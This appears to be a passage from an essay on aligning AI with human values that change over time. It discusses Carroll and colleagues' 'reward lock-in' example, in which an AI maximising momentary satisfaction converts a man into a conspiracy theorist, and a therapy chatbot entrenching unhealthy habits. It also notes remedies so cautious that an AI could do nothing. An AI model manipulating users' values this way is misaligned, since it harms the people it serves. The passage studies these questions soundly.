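Even an AI that served a fixed set of people would face a related problem, because those people's values change. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence of this from psychology, economics and sociology. In surveys, values differ between generations, and the differences are closely linked to economic security and the stability of institutions. Adolescents give more weight to novelty and their friends' approval, while older people give more to meaningful relationships. People also often value an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it, particularly if they had no strong preference beforehand.

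Measuring preferences can change them too. In one experiment, people viewed a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survived than when told how many died, although the probabilities were the same. This is a problem for Hibbard's interviews, because the acting agent supplies the software that shows modelled people each possible future. Unless the designers specify the presentation carefully, the ratings might depend on which parts of a future people see first.

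An AI that talks to millions of people every day will therefore influence the values it is trying to learn. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give an example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. An AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he hates the idea, so the first showing scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing scores 100. Ten showings score −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, compared with 0 for leaving him alone, so an AI that maximised the total of Bob's satisfaction at each moment would convert him.

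If the AI used Bob's original values throughout, it would leave him alone. But if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the AI started, the same rule would keep him one, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned a patient's preferences at the first session might encourage unhealthy habits of thought that the patient was about to question.

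The numbers alone can't determine whether the original Bob should decide. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers that describe the conspiracy case could also describe one in which the influence seems desirable, such as an AI persuading a frightened man to learn to swim. If the AI's world model included Bob's state of mind, the AI could predict exactly how he would change, but it would still have to choose which Bob's judgement to follow.

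Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of making this choice. Some led the AI to influence people in ways they would probably not want, and others were so cautious that the AI could do nothing in many situations. The examples are deliberately simple, so they don't show that every practical assistant must fail. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends who change, even without a theory of how to do it.

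Culture has always changed human values, but the brain limits how far those changes can go. Genetic engineering and brain implants could remove many of those limits. Suppose parents chose genes that made their children slightly more content with whatever they had. Each generation might approve of the change, and after ten generations the AI might be serving people who would accept almost anything. It could have learned people's values perfectly at every stage. This last generation would see nothing wrong with a result that people alive today might consider a disaster.

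### What the remedies cost

A useful AI can hardly avoid influencing people's values, even if its designers tell it not to. Even chess programs have changed how people think about chess. Designers could instead have the AI estimate what people would have valued if it had never existed. It would then have to predict the history of a world without AI, and nobody could check the prediction.

Another option is to keep using the values people held on a certain date, but people in the 2020s have barely considered many of the questions that will matter later, such as how to treat a thousand copies of Karl. Averaging values over a long period is more flexible, but it mostly delays the problem. If support for a practice fell by one percentage point a year, a 50-year average would eventually fall just as fast, about 25 years behind.

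The AI could also ignore changes in values that came from lies, threats, addiction or brain damage. Most people already discount such changes when they judge what someone really wants, so this is probably the least controversial remedy. It would still allow changes from education, fashion and friendly persuasion, which together can alter a society's values a great deal. Kanwal and Tran go further and would have designers govern how values develop, so that changes are coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and endorsed by people on reflection. These are sensible aims, but someone has to decide what counts as manipulation, and people whose values have changed may judge this differently from people whose values have not.

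A stronger safeguard would penalise changes in values more heavily the further they moved from a starting point. Designers could apply the penalty to inherited instincts, such as affection for children, and leave culture free to develop. This would limit the drift towards contentment in the genetic example. It would also penalise a genetic change that made people less willing to dehumanise their enemies, though many would consider that change an improvement. If nobody could later alter the penalty, one generation would permanently restrict how the values of all later generations could change.

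### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could partly measure how much an AI changes people's values by giving an AI assistant to some volunteers and not to others, and following both groups for several years. At the start, they would ask everyone which changes in themselves they would welcome. At the end, they would show each group how the other had changed and ask which changes were improvements. If the two groups mostly agreed, an AI could rely on such judgements with some confidence when updating its values. If each group preferred its own values, as the two Bobs do, further studies would not show which group's values to follow.

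The choice also depends on whether people can correct the AI later. If they can replace its goal every few years, using today's values does little harm, so Hibbard's worry about outdated values is much less serious. If they can set the goal only once, a fixed base could preserve today's prejudices forever, and an evolving one could lead to values that nobody alive now would accept. The uncertainty is then a strong reason to delay setting the goal.

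Neither kind of base gives the person born in 2150 a say before the AI makes the choices that determine who that person is. Updating *D* would include them only once they existed. Until then, they depend on present members caring about them or on a separate rule, such as a minimum standard of life for whoever is alive in 2150. Such a rule avoids the non-identity problem because it doesn't refer to particular people. The designers would still have to choose the standard, and the rule would not determine how many people there should be.
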